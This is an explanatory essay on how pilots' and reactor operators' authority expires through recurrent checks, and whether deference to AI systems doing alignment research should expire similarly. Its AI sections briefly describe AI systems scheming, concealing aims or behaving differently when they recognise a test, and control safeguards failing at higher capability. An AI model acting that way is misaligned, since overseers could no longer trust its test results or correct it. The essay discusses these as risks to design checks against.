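# Recurrent proficiency checks for pilots and reactor operators, and expiring deference to AI alignment researchers

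## Why authority to fly or run a reactor expires, and why the question arises for AI

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators qualify once, through long training and a hard test, but they keep their authority only while they stay in recent practice and pass further tests at set intervals. For pilots, the main recurring test is the proficiency check, which an examiner usually gives in a simulator. Reactor operators go through requalification, a continuing programme of training and examination. AI developers, meanwhile, have begun to hand parts of their own research to AI systems, including research meant to keep such systems safe, and they may come to act on results that no person can fully check. Some of the reasons for making a pilot's authority expire may also apply to trust in AI research of this kind, but others plainly do not.

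Suppose a captain at a US airline passed a proficiency check in June 2025 and completed a simulator course that December. Her next check was due in June 2026, but the simulator broke down, the rebooked session clashed with her leave, and it is now August. Under the federal aviation rules as of May 2025, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 14*, she needs a proficiency check within the preceding 12 calendar months in the type of aircraft she flies, and either another check or an approved simulator course within the preceding six. A check taken one month early or late counts as taken in the month it was due, according to *§ 121.401 Training program* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. She could therefore have taken the check in July, but now she may not fly passengers as a captain until she passes.

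She can't serve as captain on one type of aircraft until she passes a test, though nobody has found anything wrong with her flying. She still holds her pilot certificate, the American term for a licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues pilot certificates without an expiry date, and according to eCFR's *§ 61.19 Duration of pilot and instructor certificates and privileges* they stay valid unless the holder surrenders them or the agency suspends or revokes them. Her record would still meet the proficiency-check rule for a first officer, because the intervals for pilots other than captains are twice as long.

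A pilot's certificate is a lasting qualification showing that she once met a standard, but her current permission to fly depends on fresh evidence that she still meets it. The rules for reactor operators are stricter because the qualification itself expires. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers only one plant and ends after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the company that runs the plant. Within those six years, the operator can lose permission to operate the controls in a single quarter.

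### Time, practice and failure

The captain in the example had to stop because of elapsed time, the oddest of the three things that end authority because it involves no bad news. Her skill in August is very probably what it was in July, but the last good evidence of it is now older than the FAA is willing to rely on, and the burden of proof is on her and her employer. An expiring permission ends even if nobody looks for a fault, whereas revocation requires an official to find one, gather evidence for it and act.

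Authority expires sooner for those with too little recent practice. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, an airline may not use a pilot who has not made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days, though landings in a good enough simulator count. A relief pilot on long-haul routes can spend hundreds of hours in the cruise and still fall short. To return, the pilot must make three take-offs and landings observed by a check pilot (a pilot the FAA has approved to test others), including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient, and may ask for more manoeuvres first. Reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. To return, an operator who falls short must work 40 hours on shift under a colleague's direction,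 including a complete tour of the plant.

A minimum amount of practice is weaker evidence of skill than a test. Three landings in 90 days show that a pilot has been practicing, but nobody grades those landings unless the pilot has already lapsed. The rule is a simple way to predict skill, because people who have not done something lately tend to do it worse.

Of the three, only a failed check gives the airline reason to doubt the pilot's skill. Even then, a check pilot who sees a manoeuvre go wrong may give extra training on the spot and have the pilot fly it again, so a recorded failure is one that coaching did not fix. A pilot who still cannot satisfy the examiner must pass a proficiency check before serving again, and eCFR's *Subpart G—Crewmember Testing Requirements* applies much the same rule to commuter and charter pilots.

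These rules keep a pilot from flying only if the people who make the roster check the dates. India TV (2025) reported that India's aviation regulator fined Air India 3 million rupees on 29 January 2025 because one of its pilots had operated a flight in July 2024 without the required three take-offs and landings. The regulator also complained of "recurrent rostering issues" at the airline. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet drawing on other media reports, described two more Air India cases: a co-pilot who reportedly flew after failing a proficiency check and before completing the corrective training, and a senior captain who flew on a lapsed English-language qualification. Together, the cases cover all three ways permission can lapse, through lack of recent practice, a failed check or the passage of time. Each pilot flew after permission had ended on paper. A few press reports about one airline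 can't show how often this happens, but they do show that an expiry rule can fail when somebody has to act on it.

### What a check is meant to catch

The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024), a rule about health requirements for examiners, briefly explains the purpose of checking. Check pilots make sure that a pilot meets the standard in a particular aircraft before leaving training and continues to meet it in ordinary service. Checking pilots again in service makes sense only if they can lose competence they once had.

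Authority expires partly because skill fades. In *Experience vs. Proficiency*, a June 2026 opinion piece for the Flight Safety Foundation, Raul Bonadia Rodrigues, an airline transport pilot and quality auditor, separates three things that aviation tends to treat as one. Experience is what a pilot has done, currency is whether the pilot meets the legal minimum of recent practice, and proficiency is what the pilot can do now, in this aircraft, to the required standard. A pilot can be experienced and current without being proficient. Bonadia argues that skills pilots do not refresh become harder to use under pressure, and that the pilots may not notice.

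Bonadia also worries about habit. A checklist item that a pilot once performed deliberately becomes automatic, and then an interruption or a false memory can lead the pilot to skip it. His example is Dale Snodgrass, a veteran military and airshow pilot who died in July 2021 when his light aircraft crashed while taking off from an airport in Idaho. US accident investigators found that Snodgrass had not removed the lock that holds the flight controls still on the ground, and had not properly checked the controls before take-off. The accident illustrates Bonadia's point that long experience does not rule out an elementary omission. It is much less clear that a periodic test would have prevented it, because pilots tend to remember to check the controls when an examiner is sitting next to them.

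Pilots and operators can also fall behind when equipment or procedures change, even if their skills haven't declined. The yearly knowledge test for commuter and charter pilots therefore covers new equipment, procedures and techniques where they apply, and a plant's requalification programme must keep operators up to date on changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence. A change-triggered check is one that somebody must take because the person or the machine has changed, whatever the date, and it addresses a different concern from checks required at fixed intervals.

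A separate system of medical checks mostly handles ill health. Pilots hold a medical certificate alongside the pilot certificate, and reactor operators have a medical examination every two years. A retired captain with a heart condition may still be a good judge of another pilot's flying, and the FAA's 2024 rule allows a check pilot without a medical certificate to keep examining others in the air, as long as he or she is not a required crew member.

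The test requires pilots to show mastery. Commuter and charter pilots must each be "the obvious master of the aircraft", with the outcome of the manoeuvre never in doubt. This is a standard of ability, and a test of ability assumes that the examinee is broadly trying to do the job well. A pilot who meant harm would pass the same check without difficulty. Aviation rules don't need to state the assumption, because pilots are on board and so want to land safely. If a captain flies an engine failure well in the simulator, the examiner can infer that she would try to do the same over the sea at night, and the only doubt is whether she could.

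Nuclear regulators also check operators' conduct, but by other means. Operators are tested for drugs and alcohol, must report a felony conviction to the Commission within 30 days, and have any notices of violation on their record when they apply for renewal. A drug test is useful here because the person tested cannot pass it by performing well, and there is no obvious equivalent test for an AI system.

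### Deference to AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes experiments on how models behave after different kinds of training, the design of tests for deception, and arguments about what a good test result would prove. Deference means acting on an AI system's judgment without being able to check it fully. Running a program that an AI wrote involves little deference if someone has read and tested it first. Accepting an AI's conclusion that a new training method will keep the next model honest may involve a great deal, because a researcher can rerun the experiment and still have no good way to tell whether it measured the right thing.

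Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, uses the term more broadly. In its essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, deferring means having AI systems do virtually all of the work of developing better-aligned successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. The essay treats this as the far end of a range, since developers could also defer on some tasks while people keep others. Redwood Research expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference does.

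A careful developer might defer to AI systems because of competition, since a company that insists on checking everything will fall behind companies that do not. Speed adds to this pressure. AI systems no more capable than the best human experts might still run more than 30 times faster, on the essay's guess, and human reviewers could not keep up. Much of alignment research is also open-ended and conceptual, with little feedback from the world to show who was right, so a human's second opinion may be no better founded than the AI's first. Redwood Research also expects "control", meaning safeguards that would hold even against an AI system trying to get round them, to stop working at some level of capability. The essay still describes deferring in a rush as hugely risky and says that having more time would be much better.

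AI companies' statements suggest that they will delegate more of their research to AI. Anthropic says its Claude models write most of the company's code. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Neither statement establishes how much the companies already defer. Each company is describing itself, and OpenAI was stating a goal. Both statements concern AI development in general rather than alignment research specifically, and AI could write a large share of the code while people still make most of the judgments.

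Expiring deference is the proposal that such reliance should work like the captain's permission. A developer would grant it for a stated scope and term, and it would end unless the system passed a new check. The attraction is that continued trust would have to be justified. Without an expiry date, trust continues until somebody finds a reason to withdraw it, and the people best placed to find one may be busy or may depend on the system's help to look.

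The reasoning behind aviation's 90-day landing rule does not apply to an AI model with fixed internal parameters, because the model does not lose skill through disuse. The developer's evidence about the system does become outdated when the developer installs a new version, connects new tools, or moves the system from short experiments to month-long projects unlike any earlier test. This seems to make a stronger case for checks triggered by changes than for checks on set dates, although set dates can catch changes that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting.

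A lapse in authority is also more disruptive for an AI laboratory than for an airline. When a captain is overdue for a check, the airline calls in a reserve. A laboratory that has deferred heavily to an AI may have nobody who can take over the AI's work, and its rivals will not wait while it runs a test. But a mistaken renewal could do damage that outlasts the system that passed, because an AI that does alignment research helps to shape its successors.

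The hardest difference between checking a person and checking an AI is whether the examiner can assume good faith. Some researchers fear that an AI system could scheme, meaning deliberately conceal aims that conflict with those of its overseers, or could behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Redwood Research regards scheming as a large part of the difficulty of deferring safely, but for most of its essay it assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and misleading tests. This is a reasonable way to divide up a long problem, but it gives the AI the same benefit of the doubt that a check pilot gives a captain, with much less to support it.

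Whether a developer's reliance on an AI system for alignment research should expire unless renewed therefore depends a good deal on what renewal would involve. The important details are what the system would have to do, how often or after which changes it would have to do it, and whether passing would be any evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

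## How airline pilots are checked and rechecked

In an ordinary year, the captain whose permission lapsed in August would meet an examiner or instructor at least three times. She might have her proficiency check in June, her line check in September and her simulator course in December. In a line check, an examiner assesses a captain on a normal scheduled flight. She must also make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, which a captain on short domestic routes can do in a few days' work.

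First officers have an easier time. For pilots already established in their jobs, the standard US rules in eCFR amount to this:

| Within the preceding | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | No separate requirement | Proficiency check or line-oriented simulator course |
| 12 months | Proficiency check in the type of aircraft flown, and a line check | Proficiency check or any approved simulator course |
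| 6 months | Proficiency check or approved simulator course | No separate requirement |
| 90 days | Three take-offs and landings in the type | Three take-offs and landings in the type |

As worded, the proficiency-check rule lets an established first officer take a simulator course in place of every further check. eCFR's *Training Program* requires the course to include at least four hours at the controls, with a briefing before and after. The course can either cover the same manoeuvres as a check or consist of line-oriented training, in which a full crew flies two simulated legs of the kind the airline operates, deals with plausible faults and emergencies, and practises managing the workload and monitoring the flight. A pilot can't fail the course in quite the way they can fail a check, but the instructor must certify at the end that the pilot is proficient.

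The grace month keeps the captain's due date from moving earlier whenever the airline books her check early, but it also allows a longer gap between checks. If she takes one year's check on 1 May and the next year's on 31 July, both count as June checks, even though they are almost 15 months apart.

The 90-day rule allows no such leeway. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for long-haul relief pilots, and during the pandemic many domestic pilots had to make them too. The simulator's operator may not reposition the aircraft directly onto final approach, so the pilot has to fly a full circuit each time.

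### What a pass covers

Until 12 March 2019, a captain who flew two types of aircraft could meet the annual check requirement with a check in only one of them, according to the January 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. Since then, she has needed a check in each type she is to fly, although the FAA can relax this rule for aircraft it has found to be closely related, and can reimpose it at any time.

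The FAA's requirements also depend on the airport and the pilot's role. To fly into an airport that the FAA has designated as special, perhaps because of surrounding mountains, a captain generally must have studied it from approved pictures, or she or her first officer must have landed there within the past 12 months. A first officer who takes over while the captain rests during cruise does not have to meet the captain's requirements for a line check, six-monthly training or recent landings.

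Passing the test also doesn't give full authority to a pilot who is new to an aircraft type. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the pilot must normally fly 100 hours in airline service within 120 days of the test to consolidate the new skill. Until a captain has 100 hours in command of the type, she must add 100 feet to the height at which she abandons an approach if she can't see the runway, and she needs an extra half-mile of visibility. If her first officer has fewer than 100 hours in the type, she must make the take-offs and landings herself at special airports, on snowy runways and in crosswinds above 15 knots, unless she is a check pilot. These restrictions end as the pilots gain hours, without a further test.

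### In the simulator

The June check starts with an oral or written examination on the aircraft's systems, limits and emergency procedures, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix F to Part 121*. The captain also inspects the aircraft, which she may do from pictures. She then makes a normal take-off, one into simulated cloud and one in a crosswind, and the check pilot can combine some of these. On another take-off, the check pilot simulates a failure of the most critical engine just after the aircraft passes the speed beyond which it is too late to stop.

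Most of the rest of the check covers approaches and landings. She flies an approach on the instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide an aircraft to the runway, and then another by hand with an engine out. She flies two other kinds of instrument approach, breaks off at least two approaches and climbs away, and lands with half the engine power gone. In between, she makes steep turns and recovers from the first signs of a stall, which is the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The check pilot can add fires, smoke, loss of cabin pressure, and hydraulic or landing gear failures to the extent he or she thinks necessary to establish that the captain knows the procedures.

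The list is public, and a captain who has taken ten checks has a good idea what the next one will contain. The check pilot still has some freedom and may fail an engine at any moment, choose the weather, or ask for a stall recovery in the middle of a turn.

A check pilot may also waive the steep turns and two of the three stall recoveries if the pilot being tested is currently qualified or has recently completed training. The FAA's *Pilot Training and Checking* (2016), which is nonbinding guidance, advises against company policies that make these waivers automatic, and against waiving anything for a pilot whose flying only just meets the standard. A strong pilot may therefore take a shorter test than a weak one, which saves simulator time but makes their passes harder to compare.

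The standard is partly numerical. On final approach, under the same guidance, the captain should hold her heading within 10 degrees, or keep the needles that show her position relative to the beams within a quarter of full scale. On an approach without vertical guidance, once she has reached the minimum height, she may drift up to 50 feet above it but not below it. Airlines are supposed to adapt these figures to their own aircraft. Appendix F also requires "good judgment commensurate with a high level of safety", which has no numerical standard. The check pilot assesses it from how the captain follows procedures, how she handles situations that no procedure covers, and how prudently she chooses what to do.

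If a pilot flies the engine-out approach badly and the check pilot decides to coach her, the check pilot should first suspend the check and tell her clearly when it stops and resumes. Even if she then passes, the airline's record must show the first failure, the coaching and the result of the retest, because a pass after coaching is weaker evidence of what she could have done on the previous day's flight than a pass at the first attempt.

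A captain who misses the due date also needs retraining. US aviation rules call this requalification training, which differs from requalification for reactor operators.

Check results can count against the training department as well as the pilot. An airline may let a pilot who is progressing well skip some scheduled training hours if an instructor recommends it and the pilot then passes the check. If the FAA finds that pilots failed 20 per cent of these checks at one training base over six months, the airline can no longer shorten training there until the training improves.

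Simulators are checked too, because a captain who learned to handle an engine failure in an inaccurate one might pass her check and still be wrong about how the aircraft behaves. The FAA must approve each simulator for the particular aircraft type and manoeuvre. The operator must modify it when changes to the real aircraft affect how that aircraft flies, and someone must test it every day before use and log any faults.

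### Who does the checking

An FAA inspector can give a proficiency check, but a check pilot usually does. The FAA approves check pilots based on their knowledge, experience and demonstrated ability to evaluate other pilots. The airline must provide enough of them, though it can hire a training centre to do some of the work. The examiner therefore often works for a company that needs the pilot to return to flying.

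This seems an obvious conflict of interest, which the rules limit but don't remove. An FAA inspector must watch a newly trained or promoted captain on at least one flight. Any crew must also give an inspector who presents credentials free access to the flight deck. Check pilots have professional reasons to be strict too, since they may well be flying with the same colleague next month. But the airline supplies the examiner for most recurrent checks, and the FAA relies on approval, records and occasional observation to keep that examiner honest.

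In September the captain's line check is flown in a real aircraft on a real route. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Line checks* requires at least one flight over a typical part of the airline's network and, on ordinary scheduled services, a check pilot who is currently qualified on both the aircraft and the route. Under the Code, even the best simulators can't replace the line check, though the FAA accepts them for nearly all other training and checking.

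A line check takes place on a flight with passengers on board, so it includes no staged emergencies such as engine fires. The check pilot watches how the captain briefs her crew, works through checklists and handles a late departure or a change of runway. This kind of work fills nearly all of her career, and the simulator check mostly skips it. If she flies two types of aircraft, she needs a line check in only one, so regulators evidently expect this sort of competence to carry over between aircraft better than emergency handling does. The captain knows she is being examined during a line check. Some airlines also send observers who don't grade anyone, to learn what crews do when they aren't being tested.

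### The calendar in Europe and Australia

European captains follow a similar schedule with slightly more testing. Under the European Union's traditional airline rules, both captains and first officers take an operator's proficiency check every six months and a line check every year. They can't simply replace every other proficiency check with a simulator course, as American captains can. A pilot's rating to fly a particular type of aircraft also expires after a year unless renewed through a further check, which airlines generally combine with one of their own.

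Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) has long required twice-yearly checks for scheduled passenger services, aircraft above 5,700 kilograms and some other operators. Since February 2025, it has required them for all operators whose pilots fly passengers, cargo or medical patients at night or under instrument flight rules, which are the rules for navigating without relying on the view outside. The checks also apply to some complex aerial work.

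This brought in small companies that may own several light aircraft of different makes, and separate checks in each could be expensive. CASA therefore lets operators combine checks across types if the systems and emergency drills are similar enough. For example, many light piston aircraft from Piper and Cessna share much the same engine-failure drill, so CASA sees no need for a pilot to demonstrate it twice. Where emergency procedures differ significantly, the pilot needs a check in the specific type.

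The 2019 American rule and the Australian guidance both address how far a pass in one aircraft type can count as evidence of a pilot's proficiency in another. The FAA requires a check in the type by default but allows exceptions, whereas CASA leaves more of the judgment to the operator, within procedures that CASA has approved. An AI developer would face the same problem if it wanted one version's test results to cover the next.

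### The Advanced Qualification Program

The standard American check applies one list of manoeuvres to every airline. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (1990) created a voluntary alternative, usually called AQP, which most large US airlines now use. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005) moved AQP from a special regulation into the main airline rules.

An airline that wants to use AQP first analyses what its pilots have to do in each seat of each type of aircraft. It uses this analysis to set objectives, each with conditions and a standard of performance. It can then propose to depart from traditional practice in what, how, when and where it trains and tests. The FAA's local office and its national AQP office both review the proposal.

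The main test at the end of training is normally a line operational evaluation. A full crew flies a realistic simulated trip with built-in problems, and the evaluator grades both their handling of the aircraft and their crew resource management, which is the effective use of everything available to them, including one another. A captain might find that an electrical fault has disabled some equipment, the weather at her destination is getting worse and the cabin crew want an answer about a sick passenger. No single manoeuvre is difficult, but the evaluator watches whether she lets the passenger distract her from monitoring the fuel.

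The rules initially limit recurrent training cycles under AQP to 24 months, with an evaluation in each half. The FAA may extend the cycle to as much as 36 months if the airline can show that a longer one is warranted. To show this, the airline needs to know how well pilots' skills last. An ordinary check is a poor measure of that because pilots prepare for it and may have just had a practice session.

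Under AQP, airlines use first-look evaluation to judge how often pilots need to train a manoeuvre. When the captain arrives for her recurrent training, the instructor asks her to fly certain manoeuvres before any briefing or practice, and grades them. Suppose one is the engine-out approach. If nearly all the airline's captains fly it well after a year away from the simulator, the airline has some grounds for keeping the same interval. If their grades have slipped since the end of the last course, it should train that approach more often. In either case, the captain then practises the approach until she is proficient.

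A first look is the closest a scheduled test comes to measuring how well a pilot was flying the week before. It is still imperfect, because the pilot knows the date of the visit, can read the manual the night before, and may have heard which manoeuvres to expect from colleagues who were checked in the spring.

Airlines collect these grades and those from the later evaluations, and send the FAA performance data without pilots' names. The FAA says that detailed documentation, data collection and analysis allow it and the airline to monitor a programme that no longer follows the standard list. The airline has to produce more evidence in return for more freedom. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the FAA can order an airline that departs from its approved programme to revise it, or can withdraw approval and require a schedule for returning to traditional training. Withdrawal is a credible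 threat because the traditional system is still in force.

Supporters say AQP fits training to the work crews do and lets it be corrected when the data show a weakness. When the FAA proposed making AQP permanent, the Air Line Pilots Association, the Air Transport Association, the Regional Airline Association and American Airlines all backed the proposal, though they wanted some details changed. Pilots' unions and employers rarely agree about testing. Their agreement here shows that AQP was workable for the people who had to use it, but it isn't evidence that AQP makes flying safer.

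### Evidence-based training

In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, took competency-based training further in its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (Doc 9995). The manual's supporters argued that regulators had built the traditional list around the accidents of early jets, then kept adding items while removing few. Modern airliners are more reliable, and their crews tend to get into trouble in less standard ways, such as by misunderstanding what the autopilot is doing or continuing an approach they should have abandoned.

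Evidence-based training uses accident reports, flight data and training records to help decide which situations belong in the programme for each generation of aircraft. The term does not mean that trials have shown that pilots trained this way have fewer accidents.

In the European Union, rules adopted in 2020 allow an approved airline to replace its traditional recurrent training and checks with this kind of programme. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepared the rules. Each pilot completes at least two simulator modules a year, and each module has three parts:

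1. In the evaluation phase, the crew flies a realistic scenario and the instructor grades the pilots' competencies, looking for what each of them needs to work on.
2. In the manoeuvres phase, the pilots practise demanding handling tasks, such as an engine failure on take-off, until they are proficient.
3. In the scenario phase, they fly further realistic situations, which the instructor can choose to suit the weaknesses that showed up in the evaluation.

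The evaluation comes before the training and shapes it, as a first look does. But pilots are graded on a whole flight, rather than on a manoeuvre as is usual in a first look.

European programmes use nine competencies: applying knowledge, applying procedures, communication, flying with the automation, flying by hand, leadership and teamwork, problem-solving and decision-making, situational awareness, and workload management. Each has a list of behaviours that an instructor can see or hear. For workload management, for instance, the instructor checks whether the pilot plans ahead, delegates tasks and recovers from interruptions.

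Grades usually run from 1 to 5. The instructor bases the grade on how many of the relevant behaviours the pilot showed, how often the pilot showed them when needed, and how the flight turned out. A 1 means the pilot's weakness led to an unsafe situation, and the pilot can't return to ordinary flying without more training and a satisfactory reassessment. A 2 is the lowest acceptable grade. It lets the pilot keep flying but shows the airline where improvement is needed.

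Such grades are of little use if one instructor gives a 2 for a performance that another would give a 4. EASA's rules therefore require airlines to standardise their instructors and to keep checking that they agree. An airline might show all its instructors the same recording of a simulator session, compare their grades, and retrain those who are consistently harsh or lenient. Experiments can measure how closely trained examiners agree in practice.

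### One approach, graded twice

Suppose the captain is hand-flying an instrument approach to a wet runway, in cloud, with one engine shut down. She keeps the needles well inside the quarter-scale limit and lands in the right place. But she was slow to ask the first officer to start the engine checklist, and then interrupted him twice. When he read out a new report that the wind had shifted behind them, she thanked him but did not ask whether the runway was still long enough, although it was.

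| What she did | Manoeuvre grading | Competency grading |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed close to the beams and landed normally | Within tolerance | Flying by hand: 4 |
| Called for the checklist late and interrupted it | Satisfactory if the crew finished it in time | Workload management: 2 |
| Did not work out what the new wind meant | No tolerance broken, though the check pilot may question her judgment | Problem-solving and decision-making: 2 |
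| Explained clearly what they would do if they had to climb away | No separate mark | Communication: 4 |

A check pilot working from the list would probably pass her and might mention the wind afterwards. An instructor grading competencies would also let her keep flying, but would put the two low grades in her record, and her next scenario might involve a diversion with more to do than she has time for.

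Suppose a second captain flies the same approach and a gust pushes him half a scale off the beam. He breaks off at once, climbs away, gives the first officer the radio and the checklist, works out the landing distance and flies a tidy second approach. His first approach was outside the tolerance, so the check pilot would have to decide whether he failed the manoeuvre or sensibly chose to go round. On the competency scale, the captain might get a 3 for flying by hand and a 4 or 5 for nearly everything else.

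Many passengers would rather fly with the second captain, and that is roughly the argument for competency grading. Its supporters say the next serious emergency will probably not be on any list, so examiners should assess the abilities a crew would bring to any emergency. They also dislike tests that pilots can rehearse item by item, because rehearsal may make pilots look better than they are.

The case for testing set manoeuvres against tolerances is strongest for an engine failure on take-off, when the crew has seconds to respond correctly and good communication will not make up for pressing the wrong rudder pedal. A fixed list means every pilot has shown the skill within a known period, and a tolerance gives pilot and examiner a definite standard to refer to in a dispute. A pilot who thinks he stayed within a quarter-scale deflection can ask to see the simulator's recording, but one who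 gets a 2 for situational awareness has much less evidence to cite.

Competency grading also relies on a pilot's habits carrying over from a simulated emergency to a different one in the air. People do seem to have fairly general habits, such as taking on too much themselves when they are busy. Anyone grading an AI system's judgment from a handful of research tasks would need separate grounds for thinking that its behaviour carries over in the same way.

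The two methods overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Evidence-based training keeps a manoeuvres phase, and a check pilot who was worried enough about the first captain's decisions could fail her under Appendix F's requirement for good judgment. The methods differ most in how they treat a weakness that is not bad enough to fail. If the first captain passes a traditional check, she might not return to the simulator for six months, and the next instructor does not have to work on how she divides the workload. Under evidence-based training, that instructor could start from her 2s.

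## How reactor operators are requalified

A reactor operator's licence lasts six years, and the operator must keep passing tests to go on using it. Part 55 of the US nuclear regulations, in the August 2026 edition on eCFR, requires every operator to complete a requalification programme of no more than 24 months and then start the next one promptly. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. Over a full licence term, an operator will go through at least three programmes and about six operating tests.

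The company that runs the plant does most of the examining. It designs the programme, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve, and writes and grades the tests. Airlines also test most of their own pilots. The NRC tested every operator itself for several years, then decided it would do more good by inspecting the plants' programmes. Anyone who wanted an AI system to re-earn its authority would face the same choice between testing the system and auditing the developer's tests.

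### Training and the yearly test

Reactor operators work the controls under the direction of senior operators. Part 55 describes a default programme for both, beginning with lectures on nine subjects that range from reactor theory to the regulations. The plant should give most attention to subjects where examination results or its own operating experience show a weakness.

Operators also have to practise the 27 control manipulations and plant events listed in Part 55, though some apply only to certain reactor designs. They practise 12 of them every year, including start-ups, shutdowns, reactor coolant leaks and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including a stuck control rod and a break in the main steam line. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. A senior operator gets credit for directing an exercise without touching the controls.

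If the NRC approves, a plant can replace much of this with a programme based on a "systems approach to training". The plant analyses the job, bases its training objectives on that analysis, and revises the training when operators' performance at work shows a need. This resembles the arrangement the FAA offers airlines under AQP, but reactor operators must still take the written examination and the yearly operating test.

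In the operating test, the operator must show that she understands and can do a broad sample of the job. A whole crew usually takes the simulator part together. For example, a coolant leak might begin while one emergency pump is out for maintenance, and then an instrument might give a false reading. One operator watches the pressure, another starts the remaining pumps, and the senior operator works through the emergency procedure and decides when to move to the next step. For the rest of the test, each operator usually performs or talks through single tasks alone.

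Evaluators grade both the crew as a whole and each member. A crew grade can reveal poor communication that individual tests would miss. But a strong crew can compensate for a weak member, who may then seem more capable than she would with other colleagues.

Part 55 sets stricter requirements for simulators used to evaluate operators than for those used only for practice. A practice simulator must reproduce the plant's general operating characteristics and have a similar arrangement of instruments and controls. When evaluators use a simulator to judge how operators handle emergencies, it must reproduce those characteristics accurately, and its controls must closely parallel the real ones. If a plant gives its operating tests on an NRC-approved simulator, practice in handling accidents and equipment failures counts only if operators do it on that simulator.

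Evaluators can instead use the plant's real control panel. The operator stands in front of it and, without touching anything, explains what she would do. This tests her knowledge but not much of her speed or coordination.

The close match matters because reactors differ more than airliners do. Two aircraft of the same type have nearly everything in the same place, but an operator who reaches for a switch where another plant has it may lose time in an accident. An AI developer can do better than any simulator in one respect, because it can test the model it intends to use. Reproducing a month-long research project in which the results matter will be much harder.

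### Absence, failure and renewal

An operator who spends April, May and June helping to plan a refuelling shutdown might work only four 12-hour shifts in her licensed role, one short of the quarterly minimum. Before she can resume that role in July, she must work 40 supervised hours in the position she will return to, and these must include the shift handover procedures.

The company then certifies that the operator has completed the required hours and that her qualifications are current. Nobody has to grade her, whereas a pilot without enough recent landings must satisfy a check pilot. The compulsory plant tour and handovers suggest that the rule is partly meant to update her on the plant's current state, since she may have lost no skill but still not know which pump the maintenance crew took apart last week.

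The hours required to stay on active duty, or to return to it, depend on the type of reactor and licence. Operators of research and test reactors need only four hours each quarter to stay active, and six supervised hours to return. A senior operator whose licence covers only fuel handling can return to duty at a power reactor after one supervised shift.

Part 55's rules on failed tests are surprisingly mild. If an operator fails a test, the NRC "may require" her to complete additional training, and to submit evidence of it, before she returns to licensed duties. The plant's programme must also offer accelerated requalification to operators whose results clearly show they need it. In practice, the NRC relies on plants to retrain and retest their own operators.

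At the end of six years the operator applies for renewal, and most of the evidence comes from her employer. The company states that she has completed the requalification programme, certifies her health, and may certify that she has done her job competently and safely. The NRC also considers its own records and must find that the plant still needs her, but it does not have to test her or watch her work.

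If she applies for renewal at least 30 days before her licence's expiry date, the licence stays in force until the NRC makes a decision. This is fair to an operator with a good record, who shouldn't lose her job because an office is slow. Copying this provision for an AI system that does alignment research would be risky, because the developer would keep relying on the system after the evidence for doing so had become too old.

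### When the regulator gave the tests

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress directed the NRC to regulate the training of plant operators, including how the NRC itself would give requalification examinations. Under the resulting rule, which took effect on 26 May 1987, to renew a six-year licence an operator had to pass an NRC written examination and operating test once during its term. Operators still had to pass their plants' own tests.

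The NRC redesigned its examinations in 1988 to follow the plants' training more closely. It then used each round both to decide whether individuals could renew their licences and to rate the plant's requalification programme.

The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994), the rule that ended these examinations, reports that the pass rate for individual operators rose from 83 to 91 per cent through fiscal year 1991. The rate for programmes rose from 81 to 90 per cent. The NRC rated 10 of the first 79 programmes it evaluated as unsatisfactory. In August 1990 it issued a notice describing the deficiencies behind those failures, and only 6 of the next 120 evaluations ended in an unsatisfactory rating.

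Operators may well have become better at running reactors. But plants may also have learned what NRC examiners looked for, especially once they could read in the notice why other plants had failed. The 1988 redesign had also brought the examinations closer to what plants already taught, which could have raised pass rates without any change in skill. The NRC published no comparison between examination results and how the same operators performed on shift, so its figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

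The numbers are also fairly small. The share of unsatisfactory programmes fell from about 13 per cent to 5 per cent, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the evaluations were independent, but the NRC must have evaluated some programmes more than once, because the country had only about 110 power reactors at the time and many of them shared a site.

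The pass rates do not measure the detection rate, which is the probability that a check fails someone who ought to fail. If 91 per cent of operators passed, 91 per cent may have been competent, or the examination may have missed half of those who were not. To tell which, the NRC would have needed a separate measure of competence.

Two-thirds of the unsatisfactory programmes had significant problems with emergency operating procedures, the written instructions that operators follow in an accident. Some plants had not trained their operators on demanding simulator scenarios. Others had revised the procedures without retraining their operators, so an operator could have attended every scheduled session without practising the current procedures. Checking operators whenever the procedures changed would have dealt with this more directly than a test every six years.

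### Why the NRC stopped

From August to December 1991, the NRC tried a different arrangement in which its examiners and the plants' own evaluators watched the same crews on the simulator, graded them independently and then compared results. The NRC reported that the results agreed. Its examiners also found the plants' evaluators competent at judging both crews and individuals, and "aggressive in finding deficiencies".

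This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The NRC gave no figure for the agreement, and when most crews pass, graders will often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed nine crews in ten at random would agree about 82 per cent of the time. The plants' evaluators also knew that the regulator was grading beside them, so they had good reason to be strict that week.

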